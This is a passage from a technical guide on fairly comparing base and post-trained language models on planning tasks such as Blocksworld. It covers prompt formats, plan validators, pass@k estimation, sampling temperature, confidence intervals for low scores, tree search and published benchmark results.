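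The same danger is clearer in Blocksworld. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8b on 100 solved four-block problems, and its score rose from 0 to 57% on three-block problems and from 0 to 44% on four-block problems. They had already found that the earlier failures were due to wrong plans, not bad formatting, so the training must have done more than fix the format. The improvement extended little to larger problems, as the model still solved under 4% of those with six blocks.

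Extra training meant to teach a base model only the answer format should contain no Blocksworld problems. The tester could train the model on a few hundred recipes and errands laid out under the same headings as the Blocksworld prompt, with one action per line and END at the bottom. As a control, the tester could train a second copy on text with the same layout but with the steps in random order. If both copies improve equally on Blocksworld, the gain came from the layout. The post-trained model should get the same extra training so that its comparison with the base model is fair.

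### Giving both models both formats

For a fair comparison, the tester should run each model both in plain text and in the chat template, with the same rules, examples and end tag, so that only the formatting differs. This isn't always possible with the original special tokens. İrsoy and colleagues note, for instance, that the tuned Mixtral 8x22B has tokens that its base model's vocabulary lacks. In that case, the tester can mark the speakers with ordinary words for both models.

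The scores in this table are invented. They show the percentage of 200 Blocksworld problems that each model solves.

| Invented scores | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 24 | 6 |
| **Post-trained model** | 33 | 45 |

A tester would report that post-training added 39 points if they used only the chat template, but 9 points if they used only plain text. The 9-point gain is about twice the standard error with this many problems, so it is not very reliable. The 30-point difference between the two results is the part of the post-trained model's lead that depends on the format. If each model gets its better format, the lead is 21 points.

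The 21-point figure is the fairest single summary of how much better the post-trained model performs when the tester has tried to help both models. But the 24% in the top left is the most relevant number for judging what the base model learned from its training text, and a poor result in the chat template doesn't invalidate it.

Picking the better format could let the tester favour one model. Trying 20 prompts on one model and two on the other would by itself produce a gap in their scores. The tester should try the same number of prompts on each model and choose between prompts using practice problems that are not in the final test. Other choices can be tested the same way, for instance by running both models with no examples and with two.

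### Copying from the example

The example in a few-shot prompt might teach the model how to solve Blocksworld, in which case the skill didn't come from pretraining, or it might give the model a plan to copy. Copying is a real problem because, in a one-example prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print in full, the solved problem and the new one need the same sequence of actions: unstack, put down, pick up, stack. GPT-3 answered correctly, but it could have done so by copying the example's plan and changing the colours.

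Copying can also produce a wrong answer. In another prompt from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 repeated the example's sequence of four actions, which was again the right sequence, but it moved the wrong block out of the way. It then tried to pick up block c while block d was still on top.

The prompt at the start of this section guards against this.

In the black, white and green example, the third action is a second unstacking. In the new problem, every block is on the table after two actions, so no choice of colours makes the copied plan legal. For a larger set of problems, a tester can write a small program that puts the new block names into the example's plan in every possible order. The share of problems this solves is the most that pure copying could achieve, so a model has to score higher to show that it is doing more than copying.

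The tester should also vary the example, ideally by running each problem with several different ones. A model that can plan should still solve most of the same problems when the example changes. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the example plan, the instruction-tuned GPT-3's accuracy on problems it had previously solved dropped sharply.

It is harder to tell whether the example teaches the task. One check is to replace it with an example that doesn't show how to rebuild a tower, such as a trivial problem that takes only two actions or a solved problem about delivering parcels in the same layout. If the base model does about as well as before, the original example was mostly showing it the format. That is harder to argue for a prompt with 200 examples, which starts to resemble a training set.

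The model might also rely on Blocksworld solutions from its pretraining data. To test for this, PlanBench includes versions that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. "Unstack green from white" might become "dax green mip white", with the rules rewritten to match. The logic is unchanged, and the prompt still contains everything needed to solve the problem. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 produced 41 correct plans out of 600 with the usual names, 7 with misleading words, and 5 with random strings. The base GPT-3 had solved so few of the ordinary problems that its score could hardly fall.

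A drop like this suggests that the model relied on familiar words, but strange words also make the rules harder to follow. The tester can separate these two causes by asking, in the new vocabulary, whether a single action is legal in a given position. If the model answers those questions well and still can't produce a plan, it has understood the rules but has trouble putting the steps together.

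## Scoring the answers

A tester can check one answer per problem, which measures how often the model succeeds on a single try. The tester can also draw many answers and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct, which measures whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. These two scores can differ greatly. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on any given try scores 1% with one try per problem and about 72% with 128. For tasks with a few permitted choices, such as "accept" and "reject", the tester can also read the probability the model gives to each choice. This measures which choice the model favors and requires no generated text.

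### Checking a plan

A validator is a program that checks a plan by carrying it out from the start state. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) accepts a plan only if it can read each action, the action's preconditions hold at that point, and the goal is true at the end. Many researchers use an existing validator, VAL, which also reports the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes.

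*Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls a plan sound if it is legal, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if it is also the shortest. Here are four plans for the problem that starts with yellow on red and blue beside them, where the goal is red on blue on yellow.

| Plan | Legal? | Reaches the goal? | Shortest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from red, put down yellow, pick up blue, stack blue on yellow, pick up red, stack red on blue | Yes | Yes | Yes, 6 actions |
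| The same plan, plus an extra pick-up and put-down of blue | Yes | Yes | No, 8 actions |
| Pick up blue, stack blue on yellow | Yes | No | No |
| Pick up blue, stack blue on yellow, pick up red, stack red on blue | No, red is not clear | No | No |

A program that applied each action's effects without testing the preconditions would accept the last plan. Its final state would have red on blue and blue on yellow, which is the goal, but it would also still have yellow on red, so the three blocks would rest on each other in a loop. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) warns that a run can reach its goal after an illegal action, so the validator has to check every step.

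The share of legal plans is a poor score by itself, because an empty plan is legal and short plans have fewer chances to go wrong. Testers can check whether a plan is the shortest by computing the minimum length with a conventional planner such as Fast Downward. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures the excess as *(length − minimum) / minimum*, so an eight-action plan is 33% too long if the minimum is six. This figure covers only plans that work, so a model that solves only easy problems may look more efficient than one that also solves hard ones, unless the tester compares them on problems both solved.

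Comparing the output with a stored solution would reject the eight-action plan, although it would be simpler than running the output. Programming tests have the same problem, since many different programs do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore ran each program against a set of tests.

Validators also differ in how they treat an action with the wrong wording. The one in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces it with the permitted action that has the smallest edit distance (the fewest letters inserted, deleted or changed). This would help a base model that strays from the format, but it can also change the meaning of the answer. With the action names in the three-block prompt, "place yellow" is closer to "pick up yellow" than to "put down yellow", so a list of synonyms is safer.

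### Drawing many answers

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* fail with probability *(1 − p)^k*, so

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 128, this is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%. A test's score is the average over its problems.

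The tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly *k* answers and noting whether any is correct gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number *n*, counted the *c* correct ones and used

*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible sets, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. If fewer than *k* samples are wrong, every set contains a correct one and the estimate is 100%.

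Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate *c/n* into the first formula instead gives a biased estimate, and that the bias is largest when *n* is close to *k*. In this example, the estimate would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If a model gets one answer right in 128, this method gives a pass@128 of 63%, although the model did succeed within 128 attempts.

A model can have a high pass@k and still be unreliable. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) compares two imaginary models. One has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. At τ = 0.8, the first model scores 0% and the second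 50%.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on *k*, the number of answers sampled per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole pass@*k* curve, because reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

The formulas assume that the attempts are independent draws made in the same way. In the maths comparison by Munjal and colleagues, the base models' 20 attempts each began with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens. The attempts don't meet that assumption, so the models' pass@20 scores are not comparable with ordinary ones.

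### Answers that are easy to guess

On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers at random has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5^8) of being right at least once in eight tries, which is what pass@8 measures. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for this reason.

Numerical answers can be guessable too. In one set of probability problems, Dragoi and colleagues found only about 30 distinct correct answers. Their starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts, but choosing at random among those 30 values would reach 99% at 128 attempts.

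Plans are harder to guess, but random choices can still produce short ones. A program that picks a random legal action at each step of the three-block problem has 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 options along the shortest solution, so it finds that solution once in 216 attempts on average. Its pass@1 is only 0.5%, but its pass@128 is 45%. A base model with the same pass@128 on such problems may have learned which actions are legal and nothing about reaching a goal. With 12 steps and three options at each, the random program's pass@128 would be about 0.02%. The tester should run the program on the actual test problems and plot its curve beside the models' curves.

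Researchers disagree about how large *k* should be. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, arguing that more attempts mostly give flawed reasoning extra chances to reach the right answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used values up to 1,024 and checked for guessing. From a 30-problem maths competition, they removed the problems that a base model sometimes got right without any written reasoning, which left 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in school maths and, leaving aside an ambiguous case, for five of six in the filtered competition.

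The reading shows that a large *k* can reveal real ability when someone checks the reasoning. A validator automates that check for plans, but it can't distinguish a plan the model worked out from one it found by chance.

### How temperature changes the curve

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so all its attempts are the same and pass@128 equals pass@1.

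Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, points out that the best temperature for a whole test can change with the number of attempts only because its problems respond differently to temperature. A higher temperature hurts where the model already favours the right tokens and can help where it favours wrong ones. On any single problem, pass@k rises with *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, so the best temperature for one attempt is also the best for a hundred. The usual explanation, that many attempts help more when they differ, is therefore incomplete.

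In Jeong's invented example, half the problems are easy and half are hard.

| Temperature | *p* on easy problems | *p* on hard problems | Pass@1, whole test | Pass@10, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 97.2% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 35% | 37.5% | 99.0% |

With ten attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the easy problems at either setting, so the gain on the hard ones matters more. The example assumes that attempts at temperature 0 still vary. The best temperature doesn't have to rise with *k*; in another of Jeong's examples, it falls from 1 at one attempt to 0.72 at three.

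Sampling temperature complicates comparisons between a base model and its RL-trained version. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the RL-trained model stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6 for both. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) raised an RL-trained model's pass@k at large *k* by using a higher temperature or by letting it sample from more of the less likely tokens. They advise treating pass@k as informative but not exhaustive. A tester can use practice problems to tune the temperature separately for each model and each *k*. A single shared setting is simpler but may favour one of the models.

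### Reading the probabilities of permitted choices

In a bargaining game the answer may be a single word, so the tester can read its probability directly. Shapira and colleagues, who used this method to predict human choices, divide the probability of accepting by the total for all permitted answers:

*normalised p(accept) = p(accept) / (p(accept) + p(reject))*

If there is a third option, such as trading with someone else, its probability is added to the sum. Computing the score takes only one pass through the model, and the result has no sampling noise.

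The division hides how much probability the permitted answers had to begin with, which is the decision-token mass. These figures are invented:

| | "accept" | "reject" | All other tokens | Decision-token mass | Normalised p(accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 4% | 75% |

Model B appears more likely to accept, but its normalised figure of 75% is based on only 4% of its probability. If 0.40 of the remaining 0.96 were on the word "No", counting that as a rejection would cut the figure to 7%. The low total probability of the two answers also makes the figure sensitive to small shifts. Moving 0.01 from "accept" to "reject" would lower Model B's figure to 50%, but Model A's only from 60% to 59%.

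Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different words for the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them. They adjust each option's score for how likely its wording is in that kind of task, whatever the question. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, raised the probability mass on the answer choices by listing them in the prompt and adding as few as one solved example, but this didn't always improve accuracy. High mass isn't evidence of skill, though it does make the normalised figure easier to trust.

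Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a partly written data record, so that the next token had to be the decision. With a plainer ending, the base models' mass fell from about 90% to below 10%. They left out any pair of models in which either averaged less than 80% on a given type of game. A model with full mass on four decisions and none on the fifth would still pass, so reporting the mass for each decision would be safer.

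This method catches only the model's first reaction, so the score may say little about how well an RL-trained model would play after reasoning.

### Very low scores

Base models often solve few or none of the problems in a planning test. The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate *p̂* on *N* problems is *p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)*. If a model solves 0 of 100, this gives 0% plus or minus nothing, as if the tester had proved that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. Standard software computes the Wilson interval, whose limits, with *z* = 1.96, are

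*[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)*

| Problems solved | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 3 of 200 | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0.5% to 4.3% |

For a score of zero, one can also use a shortcut, an upper limit of about 3/*N*, which is 3% for 100 problems. This is slightly lower than Wilson's limit because it puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side. The choice of interval matters less when the score is far from zero. For a success rate of 88% on 300 items, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives 84.3% to 91.7% by the usual method and 83.8% to 91.2% by Wilson's.

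More attempts at the same problems don't replace more problems. With 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, the tester has 12,800 results, but attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the results as if they came from 12,800 separate problems would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

If a base model and its post-trained version both solve 0 of 100 problems, the test can't rank them. Their true success rates could be 0.1% and 2%, a twentyfold difference. If those rates applied to every problem, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts (pass@128) would be 12% for one model and 92% for the other. A score of 0 against 3 is also weak evidence of a difference. If the two models were equally good and three of the 200 answers were correct, all three would come from the post-trained model about 12% of the time. When one model scores 0, the other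 needs 6 correct answers for the difference to reach the conventional 5% level in a two-sided test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing the models problem by problem when both take the same test, which usually gives a more precise result but can't help when both fail every problem.

When models score near zero, the tester needs easier problems, such as towers that take two or four actions, or many more attempts. The tester can also record how many legal actions each model writes before its first mistake. APPS, a coding test, similarly gave partial credit for the share of unit tests passed, because so few programs passed them all. Chen and colleagues chose not to use that measure. Partial credit can separate two models that both score near zero, but the higher-scoring one may still be unable to finish a plan.

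## Reading the results on plan generation and agent tasks

Base and tuned models scored near zero in an early comparison on planning. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-3 davinci, a base model, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 on 600 Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks. They tested BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion parameters, on 250 problems. Each prompt stated the rules and showed one solved problem, and each model had one attempt per problem. Fifty people tried one problem each after reading the same rules and an example.

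| | Correct plans | Success rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 6 of 600 | 1% | 0.5% to 2.2% |
| BLOOM (base) | 4 of 250 | 1.6% | 0.6% to 4.0% |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 41 of 600 | 6.8% | 5.1% to 9.1% |
| People | 39 of 50 | 78% | 65% to 87% |

The format was easier for the people, who picked actions from a list, while the models had to write every line in the expected wording. That difference can hardly explain a gap of more than 70 points. Of the 39 people who succeeded, 35 also found a shortest plan. Neither GPT model solved any five-block problem or wrote a correct plan longer than eight actions.

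Davinci's 1% success rate is so low that luck could account for much of it. In one problem that Valmeekam and colleagues print in full, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. A program that picks legal actions at random has 2, 3, 3 and 3 options at the four steps of the shortest solution, so it would find that solution about once in 54 attempts, or 1.9% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to davinci, because it had to work out which actions were legal and many of the test problems are longer. Still, six successes in 600 are very weak evidence of planning.

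### Easier tasks and the wrong base model

Valmeekam and colleagues also set tasks in which the model could reuse the example's plan. The two GPT models performed differently on only some of these tasks.

| Task | What a correct answer requires | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, goals listed in another order | Repeat the example's plan | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Same problem, goal now only partly stated | Repeat the example's plan | 67.8% | 77.8% |
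| Same problem, goal now stated in full | Repeat the example's plan | 20.3% | 60.5% |
| Same start, goal reached partway through the example | Write only the first part of the example's plan | 0% | 17% |
| An unexpected event moves a block | Make a new plan from the new position | 7.8% | 6.6% |

When the new problem looked almost identical to the example, davinci copied the plan about as reliably as the tuned model, text-davinci-002. It did much worse when the goal became longer, perhaps because the extra facts made the problem look new, and it never stopped at the right point when only part of the plan was needed. On replanning, the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. The tuned model's measured lead therefore ranged from none to 40 points, depending on the task.

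Even the 41 full plans from text-davinci-002 depended heavily on the example, since its accuracy on those problems fell sharply when the example changed. Its lead over davinci is also poor evidence about instruction tuning, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002. A fair comparison needs code-davinci-002's score. If it had solved 40 problems, instruction tuning would have added almost nothing, and if it had solved 6, nearly all of the gain would have come from post-training.

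The fine-tuned version of davinci is a better match, since it started from davinci. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it on 800 solved Blocksworld problems and used another 200 for validation. It solved 82 of 500 new problems (16.4%). In a later version of the paper, they report 122 of 600 (about 20%). Fine-tuning on the test task therefore raised davinci's score far above text-davinci-002's, but this result doesn't show what general post-training would have done.

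They took the modest result as a sign that language models rely on surface statistics in such problems. Newer models have done much better with the same kind of training. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), versions of Gemma-2-9B-instruct fine-tuned on Blocksworld averaged 99.2% on unseen problems with three to five blocks. That model has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, so the weak result in 2023 did not reflect a general limit on learning Blocksworld from examples. However, the Gemma model had already been post-trained, so its score doesn't show how well the base version would have learned.

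### What search adds to a base model

A model that writes a plan from top to bottom can't take back a bad move. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a base model does better when a search program can explore several moves and back out of dead ends. The test used LLaMA-33B, a base model from Meta, with its weights unchanged.

The program builds a tree of positions. In each position, ordinary code lists the legal actions, and LLaMA, prompted with four solved problems, gives each action a probability. A second prompt asks LLaMA what the chosen action changes, and the program updates its description of the blocks accordingly. It then rewards the action for two things: how probable LLaMA found it and how many goal conditions the new position meets. At the end of a path, the program passes the rewards back up the tree. On the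 next pass it starts from the top again and picks the action *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

*Q(s, a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(c))*

Here *Q(s, a)* is the reward expected from the action, estimated from earlier passes. *N(s)* counts the visits to the current position, and *N(c)* counts the visits to the position that the action leads to. The second term is large for actions that have rarely been tried, and *w* sets how strongly the program favours them.

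In the three-block problem with yellow on red, a first pass might stack blue on yellow, which meets one of the two goals but buries red. Later passes down that branch gain little, so the program eventually tries unstacking yellow. Hao and colleagues describe a similar case in which LLaMA's ordinary plan met one goal immediately, which blocked the other, while the search made the same mistake at first and then recovered.

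| Method | 2-action problems | 4-action problems | 6-action problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one attempt | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, ten attempts (pass@10) | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with search, 10 passes | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with search, 20 passes | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Across all 201 problems, LLaMA with 20 passes of search solved 64%, compared with about 48% for GPT-4, a much stronger, post-trained model. Ten ordinary attempts helped LLaMA far less than ten passes of search, so the gain didn't come simply from trying more often.

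Some of the gain comes from the program, however. It never considers an action that is illegal in the position it has recorded, and it checks each predicted position against the goal, which LLaMA doesn't do when it writes a plan unaided. Search can also solve these problems without a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues used Fast Downward, a conventional planner, to find shortest plans for their 600 problems in an average of 0.15 seconds each.

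Hao and colleagues ran the search with and without each of its two rewards, which gives a rough idea of LLaMA's own contribution. With both rewards, the search solved 88% of problems, apparently the four-action ones. It solved 46% with only LLaMA's probabilities, 21% with only the count of goals met, and 2% with neither, which is close to the 1-in-54 success rate of random legal moves. LLaMA's probabilities must therefore have contained information about which moves lead to the goal, although its written plans almost never succeeded. The four solved problems in the prompt may have supplied part of that information.

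Even with search, problems that needed more actions were harder to solve. With the larger Llama 2 70B and ten search passes, Hao and colleagues raised the score on 602 problems from 8% to 65% when the examples had the same number of actions as the problem, and from 5% to 51% when the examples were chosen at random. On problems that needed twelve actions, Llama 2 solved none without search. With search, it solved 32% with matched examples and 9% with random ones. In *PlanU* (2025), search also beat plain step-by-step prompting on newer small models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

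A tester who wants to know what a base model can do by itself should report the score without search. A score with search instead shows whether the model's judgment of good next moves is useful to a program that backtracks for it. An RL-trained model may do some of that backtracking in its written reasoning, so it will probably gain less from external search.

### GPT-4 as an agent

In agent tasks, a computer responds to each action, so the model can see what went wrong and try again. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the base version of GPT-4 and two post-trained releases on 195 such tasks. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, copying a simple game and answering hard science questions with a browser. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different base model.

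The simple agent program ran each command GPT-4 wrote and added the result to the text, and GPT-4 continued from there, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR gave the base model a few-shot demonstration of how an agent behaves. The base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 release on 30% (±6). METR reports a gain of 26 points, calculated before rounding, which is about as much as its best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. After METR worked on the prompts, the tools and the way the agent chose between proposed actions, the score rose from 30% to 38%, but this increase could be due to chance.

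This is a much better match than davinci and text-davinci-002, but METR spent only "a day or two of effort" on the base model's prompt. METR says better results are likely possible and would shrink the gap. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap, because METR included some types of task only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of them.

The base model's 5% looks suspiciously low. Questions from GPQA, the science test, made up a fifth of the total score, so if METR kept the usual four answer options, random answers to those questions alone would have earned 5%. The base model therefore probably lost many points because it failed to submit answers in the right form. After writing a command, a base model may also invent the computer's reply, since a reply is the most likely text to come next, and then continue from the invented result.

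Small errors of this kind add up over a long task, but post-training can fix them quickly, as the function-calling results in PostTrainBench suggest. METR's 5% is therefore best read as a lower limit on what GPT-4 had learned before post-training, and we can't tell how much of the other 25 points came from planning. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total score, so much of the test doesn't need a long plan.

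### Planning a word in advance

Researchers can also look for planning in a base model by examining the network while it writes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) does this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea.

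Nainani and colleagues' test for planning has two conditions. First, a feature must favour a particular later token that the model hasn't yet written. Second, suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the later one, and remove the later token from the output. If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, the model is improvising. They excluded cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or where the suppression turned the output into nonsense.

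In one programming task, the model had to write a program to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6*. A feature for "2" was active when the tuned model was about to write the first bracket of the formula, well before the "2" in *(n + 2)*. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a different, incorrect program.

They ran the test on 60 programming tasks that the tuned model could solve and were able to label 24 of them.

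| How the tuned model solved the task | Tasks | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvising | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |

The tuned model's perfect score is uninformative because Nainani and colleagues picked tasks it could solve. The base model's failures are more informative. All six were on planned tasks, which would happen about 1.3% of the time if the failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks. But the planned tasks may simply have been harder, in which case the base model would have failed more of them regardless of what the tuned model was doing internally.

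On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had a feature for the correct "2", but a competing feature for a minus sign led it to write the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature was enough to make it write the right one. On a task about arranging digits into the largest possible number, the base model was planning toward the word "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. The tetrahedral case supports this well, but it is a single case in a model with two billion parameters.

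This kind of planning is also much narrower than finding a plan for Blocksworld. In another programming task, the model wrote a comma because it was planning to write a "1" eight tokens later. A model could look ahead this far on every line of a Blocksworld plan and still put the lines in an order that stacks a block on top of one it needs to move later.

Conversely, a solver can produce long, valid plans without choosing any later word in advance. It can put every block on the table and then build the tower from the bottom up, choosing each action from the current position and the goal. Good output therefore doesn't prove that a model planned internally in this way, as the study's poetry example illustrates. Gemma-2-2B completed a rhyming couplet with "habit" and showed no sign of having chosen the word early, although earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme in advance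 for the same couplet.

### Newer scores for matched pairs

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), from IBM, comes closest to a matched comparison on planning for base models newer than GPT-3. It tested 22 language models with questions about plans, without having them write any. The questions cover 13 domains and are of seven kinds, such as whether an action is legal, whether a plan works and whether a fact must become true in every possible plan. The scores below are average percentages, and each prompt contained two examples with written reasoning.

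| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Four-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 55.0 | 28.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 55.5 | 37.3 |
| Granite-code 8B, base | 53.1 | 29.2 |
| Granite-code 8B, instruction-tuned | 50.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 75.0 |

All four small models score close to chance on the yes-or-no questions. Mistral's gain of nearly nine points on the four-option questions is too large to be due to chance with about 900 questions, but Granite's gain of three points might be. Mistral improved mostly on three kinds of question, and on two of them the base model had scored below the 25% expected from guessing. As on GPQA, this suggests trouble with the answer format, so part of the improvement may be better formatting. The most basic skill, recognising a legal action, didn't improve (32.3% before, 31.5% after).

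Kokel and colleagues then fine-tuned the Granite base model on questions from eight of the domains. Its score on four-option questions from the other five rose from 17% to 71%, so what it learned carried over to unfamiliar rules. Its ability to write plans improved much less. On PlanBench's 600 problems from Blocksworld, one of the eight training domains, its score rose from 24 to 44. These figures are unlabeled but are probably counts, which would make them 4% and 7%, since Llama 3 70B scored only 57 in the same table and other testers found that it solved 76 of 600 when given one example. On a second set of planning problems, about delivering parcels, the Granite model's score went from 14 to 15.

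A later study, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that planning questions test at least two separate skills. It compared statistical models of results on a harder version of ACPBench with open-ended questions. In the statistical model that fitted best, a language model needs both skills to answer correctly, and its chance of doing so is the product of its chances on each skill. A language model with a 90% chance on one skill and 20% on the other would succeed 18% of the time, and perfecting the stronger skill would raise that only to 20%.

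One of these skills, judging whether a single action is legal and what it changes, improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The other, judging what is reachable at all and what every plan must pass through, hardly improved with either. If post-training works like written reasoning, it might help a base model avoid illegal moves without helping it recognize that a goal is unreachable. Readers can't check this from the study because it names no base models.

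Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. A model's internal activity can therefore contain more information about whether an answer is valid than its output shows, even after post-training.

### Where post-trained models stand

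Post-trained models have since scored far higher on Blocksworld than the early models did. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested newer models on the 600 PlanBench problems. Llama 3.1 405B scored 62.6%, the highest of the models without special training in reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained with RL, scored 97.8%. Its score fell to 52.8% when misleading words replaced the usual names, and to 23.6% on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions.

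Llama 3.1 405B scored 62.6% with no example in the prompt and only 47.3% with one. Several other tuned models also did worse with an example, so the one-example prompt used in 2023 may have lowered text-davinci-002's score too.

By 2026 the best models could compete with specialised planning software. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since extended to newer models) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules in formal notation, with two examples from other domains and no tools.

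| Solver | Usual names, of 360 | Random strings as names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 29. In its written reasoning, the model often used the simple strategy of putting every block on the table and then stacking them from there. It also recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure after Corrêa and colleagues had replaced every name, so it may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. But in the four domains it didn't recognise, it lost only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved with the usual names.

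Smaller open models remain much weaker. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports low scores for several models, including Gemma 4 12B, which solved 5% of one set of Blocksworld problems in formal notation, and Gemma 4 26B, which solved 9%. A low score from a small base model may therefore be due as much to its size as to the lack of post-training.

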